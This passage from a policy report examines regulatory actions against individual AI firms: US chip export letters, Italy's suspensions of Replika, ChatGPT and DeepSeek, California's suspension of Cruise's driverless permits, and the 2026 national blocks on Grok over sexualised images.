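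No general rule followed. In mid-July US officials said they would lift the controls on the H20 as part of an agreement reached in trade talks with Beijing. Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025) reported that a group of former officials and researchers called the decision a "strategic misstep", and that leading Democrats said the chips would improve a key adversary's AI.

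In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and MI308 in China in return for export licences. In December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% share. BIS then turned part of this approach into a general rule. Its January 2026 revision of the licence review policy for advanced chips lets it consider applications for chips in the H200's class case by case instead of presuming that it should refuse them (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

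The restriction in the 2025 letter spread to AMD but ended in a bargain, and the next general rule loosened the controls. The main difference from 2022 seems to be what the government wanted. In 2022 officials were trying to cut off access to a whole class of technology, while in 2025 they were willing to trade the restriction for something else. A letter suits that purpose because it has no published findings that the government would have to contradict if it changed its mind. Published findings offer only limited protection against a reversal, though, since BIS also relaxed part of the 2022 policy.

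By 2026 the rules for selling advanced chips to China again came mainly from published policy, but BIS still used the letters. In July, HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) described BIS's use of them as increasing.

### When the target is a developer's supply of chips

BIS can also restrict what a single AI developer can buy by adding it to the Entity List. In January 2025 it added Zhipu, a Beijing company that develops large language models, saying its research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis.

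The list contains organisations that the government has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", are acting or may act against US national security or foreign policy. That is a more demanding standard than "unacceptable risk", and the government publishes its grounds. Listing also requires a majority vote by a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and sometimes the Treasury, whereas a letter can go out without a vote. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the letter to Anthropic had required no interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026).

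Once a developer is listed, anyone in any country must get a licence before sending it an item the listing covers, and most of the usual exceptions no longer apply. A listing reaches further than an "is informed" letter because it binds every supplier. The developer can still train models and sell access to them, and the listing itself doesn't forbid Americans to use them.

Other AI developers were on the list before Zhipu. The October 2022 rule tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations that BIS had listed between 2015 and 2021. They included the image-recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, and the speech company iFlytek. Sending them anything subject to US export regulations already required a licence. The new rule extended those regulations to more foreign-made goods, because factories outside the United States use American technology to make many supercomputer parts.

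Zhipu's listing therefore repeated a measure that BIS had used against other AI developers for years. The 2022 controls had already restricted sales of the most powerful chips to every company in China, and the listing added restrictions on less powerful hardware and other supplies.

It has no expiry date. A listed company can ask the committee to remove it, but removal requires a unanimous vote, so one department can keep a developer on the list.

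## Italy's suspension of ChatGPT and the chatbot suspensions that followed

Italy's data protection authority suspended ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched it. OpenAI restored the service in Italy 29 days later. No other European authority suspended ChatGPT, but in 2025 Italy and South Korea restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), enforces the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground, such as consent, for everything it does with personal data. The GDPR already applied to OpenAI, so the suspension was less clearly an ad hoc measure than the chip letters were. But the GDPR has no specific rules for chatbots, and the Garante could choose between a warning, a fine and a suspension if it found a violation.

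### The earlier order against Replika

The Garante suspended another chatbot, Replika, eight weeks before it suspended ChatGPT. Replika, an app from the American company Luka, generates a "virtual friend" that users can set up as a friend, romantic partner or mentor. Journalists had tested the app and reported risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), the text of the order, records that Luka asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. The chatbot kept talking even to users who said they were under age, and some of its replies were sexually inappropriate.

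The Garante also found that Luka's privacy policy did not make clear which legal ground it relied on. Luka could not rely on a contract with users who were children, because Italian law doesn't let them enter into such contracts. Most of these objections concerned minors, but the order covered every user in Italy, partly because Luka had no way to tell children from adults.

The Garante issued the order under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which lets an authority limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. Its president signed the order alone. The Garante's internal rules allow this when a case is too urgent for the four-member panel to meet, but the order lapses unless the panel ratifies it at the next suitable meeting, within thirty days.

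Luka blocked Replika in Italy and twice asked the Garante to lift the order. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the panel agreed on 22 June 2023, after 140 days, to suspend the order on six conditions. These included asking for users' ages and stopping a child who had just been refused from trying again with a different birth date. The Garante later fined Luka €5 million for the violations of February 2023. In May 2025, when Luka's appeal was pending, Garante Privacy's press release *AI* reported that the Garante had also found Luka's age checks still deficient.

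### The order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the bug could also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards. The Garante read about it in the press and opened an inquiry. On 30 March the Garante's president signed an emergency order under the same provisions as the Replika order, and the panel ratified it on 8 April.

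The bug prompted the inquiry, but the Garante's objections went much further. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later fined OpenAI, gives four grounds:

- OpenAI had not properly informed users, or other people whose data it had collected, about what it did with the data.
- It had no legal ground for using personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT gave false information about people, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate personal data.
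- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although it intended the service for people over 13.

The objections about training data and accuracy could apply to almost any chatbot trained on text from the internet. The objection about age closely follows the Replika order and reuses its phrase about replies unsuited to a child's development and self-awareness. The Garante had therefore repeated its own measure within two months, using the same legal power and emergency procedure.

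It is harder to establish whether the Replika order made the ChatGPT order more likely. ChatGPT had operated without age checks since November 2022, and the Garante took no action against it for almost two months after acting against Replika. The data leak explains the timing better than the Replika order does. The Replika case may have influenced the form of the response, since the Garante's president had just used the same procedure and knew that an American company would comply.

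The Garante published its order, but Carlo Blengino, a lawyer whose message Benedetto (2023) quoted on an Italian mailing list, objected that it did not explain why the case was too urgent for the panel to meet. The news agency AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the restriction took effect immediately and would last until ChatGPT complied with privacy law. The restriction therefore had no fixed end date, and at first the Garante did not list the changes that would end it.

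The Garante had formally restricted the processing of data about people in Italy. OpenAI chose to comply by blocking Italian users, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The block stopped the company from collecting more data from ChatGPT users in Italy, but did not affect the information on Italians that it had already used for training.

### The conditions and the return of the service

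OpenAI offered to meet the Garante on 3 April, spoke to the panel by video on 5 April and sent two letters over the following two days. On 11 April, in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the panel set nine conditions. The order would cease to apply once OpenAI had met the first seven, for which it had until 30 April. Those seven required OpenAI to:

- publish an explanation of how it trained its models on personal data, and show users the privacy notice before they registered;
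- let people in Italy object to the use of their data, including people who had never used ChatGPT;
- let them have false information about themselves corrected or, where that was technically impossible, deleted;
- stop claiming that its contract with users entitled it to train on their data, and rely instead on consent or "legitimate interest";
- ask users in Italy for their age.

Legitimate interest is a legal ground for using personal data without consent. It applies when a company needs the data for a lawful purpose and the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. The Garante accepted this ground, which gave OpenAI a way to continue training without asking permission from everyone whose data it had collected. The Garante did not require OpenAI to retrain or withdraw its models.

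On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy the same day. OpenAI had chosen legitimate interest as its legal ground. It offered the new objection and deletion form to users across Europe, a change that IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* also noted. According to Garante Privacy, OpenAI said it was still researching how to correct false statements. The age check relied on users to give their real date of birth, and those aged 13 to 17 only had to confirm that a parent had agreed.

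The remaining two conditions caused more trouble. OpenAI was supposed to agree a public information campaign with the Garante and launch it by 15 May, but it arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and placed notices in two newspapers without consulting the Garante. The Garante objected and later cited the failed campaign as one reason for the fine. For proper age verification, OpenAI chose the company Yoti in September 2023. One of Yoti's methods estimates a user's age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years.

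### The effect on Italian programmers

The sudden block gave economists an unusual chance to measure what people lose when an AI tool disappears. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in output in Italy after the ban with the change over the same days in other European countries. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced programmers in all the countries, such as a shared public holiday.

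Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% over the first two business days after the suspension, then recovered. Searches for ways to bypass internet restrictions rose in Italy, as did use of Tor, software that hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that people quickly found a way around the block and lost working time doing so.

The 50% figure covers only two days, and activity on GitHub is an imperfect measure of useful work. The researchers also could not see which programmers had been using ChatGPT, so they compared countries rather than users and non-users. Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 users and reached a more mixed result. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The ban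 probably hurt some users in Italy in the short term, but the two papers don't support the claim that it halved the country's programming output.

### Why Italy could act alone

Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU normally deals with one lead authority, in the country where it has its main EU office. Lawyers call this the *one-stop shop*. If a company has its EU base in Dublin, for example, the Irish Data Protection Commission leads any cross-border case, even when the complaint comes from Rome. The other authorities contribute but usually can't impose penalties of their own.

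A company without an EU base can't use the one-stop shop, so each national authority may act against it on its own territory, as the Garante did. OpenAI had registered an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the order, according to its account in the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court. But the Irish commission did not confirm the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment until 15 February 2024.

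Since then, other national authorities have had much less power to act against OpenAI. They can deal with purely local matters, and Article 66 of the GDPR lets them take urgent provisional measures for up to three months. Italy could still suspend ChatGPT briefly in an emergency, but it could not maintain the suspension indefinitely on its own.

### How OpenAI escaped the fine

The Garante opened formal proceedings against OpenAI on 26 January 2024, less than three weeks before Ireland became the lead authority. In November it fined the company €15 million and ordered a new six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 leak to the regulator, had not identified a legal ground before it began training on personal data, and had not properly informed people or checked users' ages.

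OpenAI sued. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the decision. The court ruled only on which authority had the power to impose the fine.

The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations completed before 15 February 2024, and it had sent Ireland only the files on continuing violations. The court rejected this distinction, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body through which the EU's national authorities jointly interpret the GDPR. Under that opinion, if a company sets up an EU base while a case is pending, the case moves to the new lead authority unless the original authority has already made a final decision. The Garante pointed out that the opinion "mainly" concerned continuing violations. The court replied that "mainly" does not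 mean "only", and that a judge would otherwise have to examine each violation in detail to determine which authority had jurisdiction. Other national authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), find the court's reasoning on competence unpersuasive and warn that it leaves a gap in enforcement while a company is launching its product. A developer could enter the European market without an office there, then open one when an investigation begins, taking the case away from the authority that started it. The Irish commission could in principle take up the old violations, but would have to start years after the events.

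The court neither decided whether OpenAI had broken the law nor annulled the 2023 suspension. The emergency order had changed the product before the dispute over competence arose, while the slower, more thorough decision ultimately had no effect. Other authorities may conclude that they should suspend first and investigate afterwards when a developer has no EU office.

### What the rest of Europe did

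Other European authorities could read the Garante's published reasons. They had the same power under Article 58 of the GDPR and, until February 2024, the same freedom to act alone. Authorities in Spain, France, Poland and several German states opened investigations, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). None suspended ChatGPT, and by March 2026 none had published a final decision on its launch period, although an official at one authority had said its decision was ready.

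OpenAI's quick compliance is probably part of the explanation. Once it had offered Europeans a new privacy notice and a way to object, a second suspension would have achieved less. The authorities also chose to coordinate, which let them respond to the Italian order without copying it. On 13 April 2023, two days after Italy set its conditions, the EDPB launched a task force on ChatGPT. According to a Garante notice reproduced by Alovisio (2023) in *ChatGPT*, its aim was to promote cooperation and the exchange of information about possible enforcement.

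The task force published its preliminary views in a report in May 2024. It divided OpenAI's use of data into stages, from collecting and filtering the training data to training on users' conversations, so that authorities could assess the legal ground for each separately. It accepted that legitimate interest might cover collecting data from the web, but suggested safeguards, such as excluding certain sources and deleting or anonymising personal data before training. It was stricter about accuracy, writing that a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes helps to inform users but doesn't by itself satisfy the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. It also said that technical impossibility doesn't excuse breaking the law.

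These views address mostly the same issues as the Garante's 2023 objections. Although the report included a common questionnaire that authorities could use with OpenAI, it still dealt with one company's product.

The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, applies to AI models in general. It answers three questions:

- *When is a trained model anonymous, and so outside the GDPR?* Only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through ordinary use, is insignificant. Authorities must judge this case by case.
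- *Can legitimate interest justify training or using a model?* Yes, if the developer has a lawful and specific purpose, could not reasonably achieve it with less personal data, and does not override people's rights.
- *What happens if a developer trained a model unlawfully?* That can also make later use of the model unlawful, and a company that deploys someone else's model should check how it was made. If the developer has truly anonymised the model, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation.

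The Opinion also lists measures an authority may take against unlawful training, including a fine, a temporary limit on processing and, in serious cases, an order to delete the model. Italy had already used temporary limits against two chatbots, and the Opinion included them in guidance for the whole EU.

The immediate cause of the Opinion, though, was a dispute about Meta, so it did not simply codify the Italian order. In June 2024 the Irish commission persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and it asked the EDPB for an opinion during the pause. In August the commission went to the Irish High Court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on Europeans' public posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. That case was separate from the later blocks on Grok over intimate images. Since every large developer was training on personal data,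 the authorities would have needed a common position even if Italy had never suspended ChatGPT.

An EDPB opinion is also not a law, though it can still decide a case, as OpenAI's successful use of the 2019 opinion showed. But Opinion 28/2024 leaves so much to case-by-case assessment that a developer can't tell from it whether an authority would suspend its model.

### Italy's block on DeepSeek

In January 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot attracted millions of downloads within days. On 28 January the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it which personal data they collected, for what purpose and on what legal ground. It also asked what they had used to train the model, how they informed people whose data they had taken from the web, and whether they stored data in China. It gave them twenty days to reply.

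The companies replied within two days that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient and, on 30 January, ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. Garante Privacy (2026) presents the order as its first decision of that year.

Much of the Garante's approach to DeepSeek came from the ChatGPT case. It used the same legal power to impose an urgent limit on processing, and its questions about training data and legal grounds matched its objections to ChatGPT. The question about storage in China was new. The Garante had also blocked ChatGPT before sending OpenAI detailed questions, whereas it questioned DeepSeek first and acted when the companies denied that the Garante had any authority over them.

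That denial probably explains why one suspension lasted so much longer than the other. OpenAI negotiated within a week and received conditions it could meet. DeepSeek's companies disputed the basis for any conditions, and Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban as still in force in March 2026, more than a year later. DeepSeek also had no EU office that could have moved the case to another country.

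The Garante has not suspended every chatbot with similar problems. It fined the company behind Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, €158,000 for violations involving personal data and the protection of minors, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*. The problem was similar to Replika's, but the Garante chose an ordinary penalty.

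### South Korea's suspension of downloads

South Korea took a milder step. Its Personal Information Protection Commission recommended that DeepSeek stop offering its app while the company fixed its handling of personal data, and DeepSeek agreed. New downloads stopped on 15 February 2025, but people who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. DeepSeek admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law when it launched, and appointed a local representative.

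Formally this was a recommendation that DeepSeek could have refused, so it was closer to the threats that Wu defended than to the Italian orders. On 24 April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent, and had sent the text that users typed to an affiliate of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The commission told DeepSeek to delete that text and establish a proper legal basis for future transfers abroad. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy and made the app available again on 28 April, after about ten weeks.

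Some of DeepSeek's other changes resemble the conditions Italy had set for ChatGPT. DeepSeek added an age check and let users opt out of having their conversations used for training. But both countries' privacy laws protect children and require companies to inform users, so the commission could have asked for these changes without knowing about the Italian case.

The commission's record makes it less likely that it directly copied Italy. In July 2023, after Italy had suspended ChatGPT over the March leak, the commission fined OpenAI 3.6 million won (roughly $3,000) for reporting that leak too late, but left the service running. The main change in 2025 was the evidence of undisclosed data transfers to other companies. Italy's order against DeepSeek came sixteen days before the Korean suspension and could have added to the pressure, but concern about user data in China gave both authorities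 a reason to act anyway.

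## California's suspension of Cruise's driverless permits

On 24 October 2023 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the permits that let Cruise run cars with nobody at the wheel. General Motors owned most of Cruise, whose AI-driven taxis had carried paying passengers in San Francisco since June 2022. Three weeks before the suspension, a Cruise car had dragged an injured pedestrian along the street, and the DMV accused the company of omitting the dragging from its account of the accident. Waymo, which ran a rival driverless service in the same city, kept its permits.

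### The collision and the briefing

Much of what is known about the case comes from a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired the day after the suspension. Cruise filed the report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates companies that carry passengers (Cruise, 2024).

Just before 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who had entered a crosswalk against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane, and the Nissan driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too. It stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove about 20 feet with her underneath, reaching 7 mph. Its software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over.

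Cruise staff briefed the DMV and the highway patrol the next day. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) says the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the longer video on 13 October.

Cruise employees remembered playing the full 45-second video. A forensic review couldn't establish which version they had shown, but Quinn Emanuel concluded that they had probably tried to play the full one over a poor internet connection. Both sides agree that nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. More than 100 employees, including some who briefed officials that day, had heard about the dragging before the meetings.

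### What the DMV decided

The DMV suspended two permits, one for *deployment*, which covered the public service, and one for testing without a driver. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites four grounds in the state's regulations, two for each permit:

- *Deployment*: the vehicles "are not safe for the public's operation".
- *Deployment*: the manufacturer "has misrepresented" information about the safety of its technology.
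- *Driverless testing*: an act or omission by the company makes its testing an unreasonable risk to the public.
- *Driverless testing*: the company is engaging in a practice that requires immediate suspension to protect people on the road.

The statement gives no facts to support the finding of misrepresentation. The testing order does give facts, but in it the DMV accused Cruise of failing to disclose the second movement, which the DMV said made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe. The DMV also reasoned that a car that moves off with a person underneath may be unable to respond safely to other accidents involving pedestrians. The car involved had been operating under the deployment permit, but the DMV had the same concern about the test cars.

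The suspension took effect at once and had no end date. Cruise could demand a hearing within 60 days, but the suspension would continue in the meantime. To get the permits back, it had to satisfy the DMV that it had corrected the deficiencies. The DMV sent a list of questions that included requests for the technical cause of the accident, proof that Cruise had tested its changes, and an explanation of why it had not initially shared the complete video. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver.

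The regulations already listed these grounds, so the suspension is a less clear example of an ad hoc measure than the chip letters. But the regulations let the DMV decide what counts as an unreasonable risk.

### Was the problem Cruise's honesty or its cars?

The reasons for Cruise's suspension matter because measures based on grounds peculiar to one firm are predicted not to spread. Quinn Emanuel blamed the company's conduct and called the suspension "a proverbial self-inflicted wound". It found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but no evidence that employees had intended to mislead anyone. For example, Cruise had sent the full video to the federal road safety regulator within hours of briefing it.

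The firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but none of the officials who had attended the briefings. Smith (2024) adds in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that GM was also a client, but the report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. The report's finding on intent therefore rests mostly on what Cruise's people remembered and wrote.

Those records also suggest that the DMV had concerns beyond Cruise's candour. On the day of the suspension, Cruise's chief legal officer told a colleague that the DMV's "main concern" was that the car had not distinguished a person from another object beneath it. He ranked the incomplete briefing second. A fuller briefing might therefore have improved relations with the DMV without saving the permits.

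Neither problem was necessarily unique to Cruise. Driverless cars are generally designed to reach a safe state when something goes wrong, often by pulling over, so another company's software could in principle make a similar mistake. In a commentary on the Quinn Emanuel report, Luu argues that the conduct it condemns in the briefing is normal in the technology industry, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large companies. If that is right, the DMV's complaint was about a common practice that came to light at Cruise because of a serious accident.

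Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, recalled asking the DMV's director in a last-minute call, "Is this what we want to do for the industry?" The DMV suspended the permits the same morning.

### Why the DMV could act against one company

A 2012 state law required the California DMV to write rules for the safe operation of autonomous vehicles. The department first adopted rules for testing with a driver in 2014, then added rules for driverless testing and deployment in 2018, according to its *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025). Each company needs its own permits.

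Under the permit system, the DMV had to decide only whether Cruise still met its permit conditions, without making a general judgement about driverless cars. It could also stop the riskiest use while allowing supervised testing to continue, and Cruise had to show that its cars were fit to return. An authority without a permit system may first have to find a legal power over a product already in use.

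The DMV had suspended a smaller developer's permit before. In November 2021, it suspended Pony.ai's driverless testing permit after one of the company's cars crashed in Fremont. The Cruise suspension repeated that action on a much larger scale. The Pony.ai case may have made officials more comfortable with suspending permits, but they had reason enough to suspend Cruise's because one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

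San Francisco's government used the case against Cruise to seek restrictions on all driverless taxi companies. The CPUC, which also regulates driverless taxis, had allowed Cruise and Waymo to expand their paid services in the city in August 2023. On the day of the suspension, the San Francisco City Attorney renewed the city's call for the CPUC to reverse what the city called the "unlimited expansion" of autonomous vehicles (*City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023).

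After Cruise's suspension, the CPUC let Waymo expand. In March 2024 it allowed Waymo to extend its paid service to Los Angeles and the peninsula south of San Francisco, and in June Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone. By April 2025, six companies had DMV permission to test without a driver and three had permission to deploy.

The DMV's treatment of Waymo is consistent with the DMV responding to something specific to Cruise. It can't show which of Cruise's failings mattered, because Waymo had not had a comparable accident or faced the same accusation of concealment. A better test would be how the DMV treated a company whose car dragged a pedestrian but which reported it fully the next morning.

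### Other action against Cruise and GM's exit

Several other authorities also pursued Cruise, but their actions don't count as replication because they all targeted the same company. Some also clearly did not depend on the DMV's decision. For example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator that had received the full video, opened an investigation on 16 October, eight days before the suspension.

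Cruise then went further than California had required. By 27 October it had paused its driverless operations in every city, and in early November it recalled the driving software in 950 vehicles. It said an update would have kept the car still after the collision. In December it cut 24% of its staff, and much of its senior leadership left.

Cruise's financial penalties were small compared with the loss of its main market. On 1 December the CPUC ordered the company to explain why it should not face sanctions for withholding information for 15 days. Fortune's *GM facing Justice Department investigation* (2024) reported that Cruise could be fined $1.5 million and had offered $75,000 to settle. It also reported inquiries by the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The CPUC eventually approved a settlement of $112,500. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5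 million over incomplete crash reports, and in November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay another $500,000.

On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business. The DMV had still not reinstated Cruise's driverless permits. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The suspension probably contributed to both problems, since Cruise spent almost fourteen months off the road in California while Waymo grew. But GM might have left such an expensive business anyway, as Ford and Volkswagen had done in 2022 when they closed their joint driverless venture, Argo AI.

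### The rules California adopted in 2026

The DMV changed the rules for every company, though it did not suspend Waymo. It held two workshops in 2023, released a draft in August 2024 and formally proposed the rules in April 2025. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records two further rounds of changes over the following winter. The department adopted the rules on 28 April 2026, according to its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some took effect immediately and others later, including the emergency-response duties, which Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* dates to 1 July.

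The new rules add graduated penalties. The DMV can now limit the size of a company's fleet, where it operates, or the speeds and weather in which its cars can drive. It can lift the limits once data show that the company has fixed the problem. The 2025 notice says these measures are for cases where "the circumstances of the incident do not require a full suspension or revocation".

California's new rules also give the DMV a formal way to investigate accidents. It can send a company a "Preliminary Information Notice" asking for initial facts about an incident, then a "Request for Information" that the company must answer within ten business days. A company that fails to comply can lose its permit. According to the final statement, requests for information and the expanded reporting duties will "amplify" the DMV's "visibility on roadway incidents". Companies must also report when a driverless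 car gets stuck in traffic or brakes hard, and their crash reports must match those that NHTSA requires. Police officers can issue a notice when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law. The company then has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

The new information process would have helped in October 2023, when the DMV went ten days without a video that it didn't know it was missing. The case may also have influenced the evidence that the DMV proposed to require before deployment. A company would have to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk of "accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The last two words describe what happened under the Cruise car and closely resemble the "further injury" cited in the suspension order.

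However, the DMV's 2025 notice explains both the information requests and the graduated penalties without naming Cruise. News Sniffer's *California proposes to allow testing of driverless heavy-duty trucks*, an archived press report, mentions the suspension right after the lesser penalties, but the reporter made that connection, not the DMV.

A more likely source for the graduated penalties is a request the DMV made in August 2023, two months before the suspension. After a collision with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. A formal power to order fleet cuts is much closer to that request than to the October suspension, so the DMV seems to have formalized its earlier request.

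Much of the package had origins other than the Cruise case. Its largest change lifts California's ban on driverless trucks weighing 10,001 pounds or more, which companies were already testing in Texas, Arizona and Arkansas. A state law passed in 2024 lets emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) attributes the safety information that companies must submit to an industry group's best practices. The department would probably have rewritten its rules by 2026 even if the Cruise car had not moved again after it first stopped, though perhaps with weaker powers to demand information.

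The suspension applied only to Cruise, but some of the problems it exposed probably helped shape rules that bind its rivals. The new penalties could make another full suspension less likely, because the DMV now has milder options. They could also lead the DMV to intervene more often, since an official who would hesitate to shut down a company's whole service may be willing to take a third of its cars off the road.

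## The blocks on Grok and the laws on AI-generated intimate images

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked the chatbot Grok within a week of one another in January 2026, after users made huge numbers of sexualised images of real people with it. All three later restored access in return for promises of better safeguards. Authorities in the UK, the EU and California left the service running and opened investigations. Accounts from October to December 2026 report no decision in any of these investigations. But an EU ban on AI systems that make such images took effect on 2 December, and it applies to every supplier.

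Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's company, since renamed SpaceXAI and then SpaceX Super Intelligence. It is available as a separate app and on Musk's social network, X. In December 2025 the company gave all users tools to generate and edit images, according to a lawsuit described in HeadTopics' *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. Anyone on X could then give Grok a photograph of a real person and ask it to undress them.

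### How many images Grok produced

The best estimate of how many sexualised images Grok posted comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports that CCDH used AI to help sort a random sample of 20,000 images from the more than 4.6 million that Grok posted publicly on X over 11 days. CCDH classed 12,995 images in the sample (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The same share of all the images is about 3 million. CCDH estimated that about 23,000 of these showed children.

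The sample is so large that chance could shift the 3 million figure by only about 1%. The figure for children is less certain. It implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so chance could move it by a fifth in either direction. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is the middle of a range, so the true number could be lower.

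The estimate of 3 million depends more on the definition of "sexualised" than on sampling error. CCDH counted images that showed sexual positions, bodily fluids, or revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. A picture of someone in a bikini therefore counted, and Musk reposted one that Grok had made of him. CCDH did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, or determine whether anyone had consented, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes. The 3 million therefore include an unknown number of images that the people shown had agreed to. The sample also missed anything users made but did not post on X.

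The New York Times counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to The Decoder. The two counts cover different periods and groups of people, but both average at least 200,000 images a day.

### The three blocks

Indonesia acted first. On 10 January, its Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs suspended access to Grok under a 2020 regulation on private online services. Article 9 requires providers to ensure that their systems don't contain, facilitate or spread prohibited content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* (2026). The minister, Meutya Hafid, said the suspension would protect women, children and the wider public from AI-generated fake pornography, and called non-consensual sexual deepfakes "a serious violation of human rights", as Marketing-Interactive (2026) reported.

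Two days earlier, xAI had limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, according to Reuters' *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026). The limit came before any country blocked Grok, so it can't have been a response to the blocks.

The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission restricted access to Grok on 11 January. It had already sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January, demanding technical safeguards against content that might break Malaysian law, including Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998. X's replies dealt mainly with how users could report images. In a statement reported by Bernama, the commission said these replies failed to address risks arising from the tool's design. It called the block a precaution while the regulatory process continued.

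On 15 January, the Philippines' information technology secretary, Henry Aguda, announced a block on Grok. The next day his department cited the Cybercrime Prevention Act in asking the telecommunications regulator to carry out the block within 24 hours, according to SunStar's *DICT blocks AI Chatbot 'Grok' over sexually explicit deepfakes* (2026).

All three governments relied on general laws that already applied to Grok, so the blocks were not the clearest examples of ad hoc measures. But the governments chose to block a whole service when they could have kept pressing the company to remove one feature.

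### Did the later blocks copy the first?

There is no clear evidence that Malaysia or the Philippines cited an earlier block as a reason for its own. Malaysia's regulator blocked Grok a day after Indonesia did, but it had sent its first notice a week before Indonesia took any action, and it received X's second unsatisfactory reply on 9 January. It might well have blocked Grok on the same day even if Indonesia had not. At most, Indonesia probably made Malaysia's decision to block Grok easier, because Malaysia would not be the first country to do so.

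The Philippine block is more likely to have been copied from other governments. On 14 January X restricted the image feature on its own network, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The Philippine government announced its block a day later, although X's restriction had weakened the reason for one. Its neighbours' example could explain why it went ahead. But the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in photographs, and officials may have prepared the block before X restricted the feature.

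Even if the Philippines did copy its neighbours, this was not replication, since the target was still xAI.

### The promises that ended the blocks

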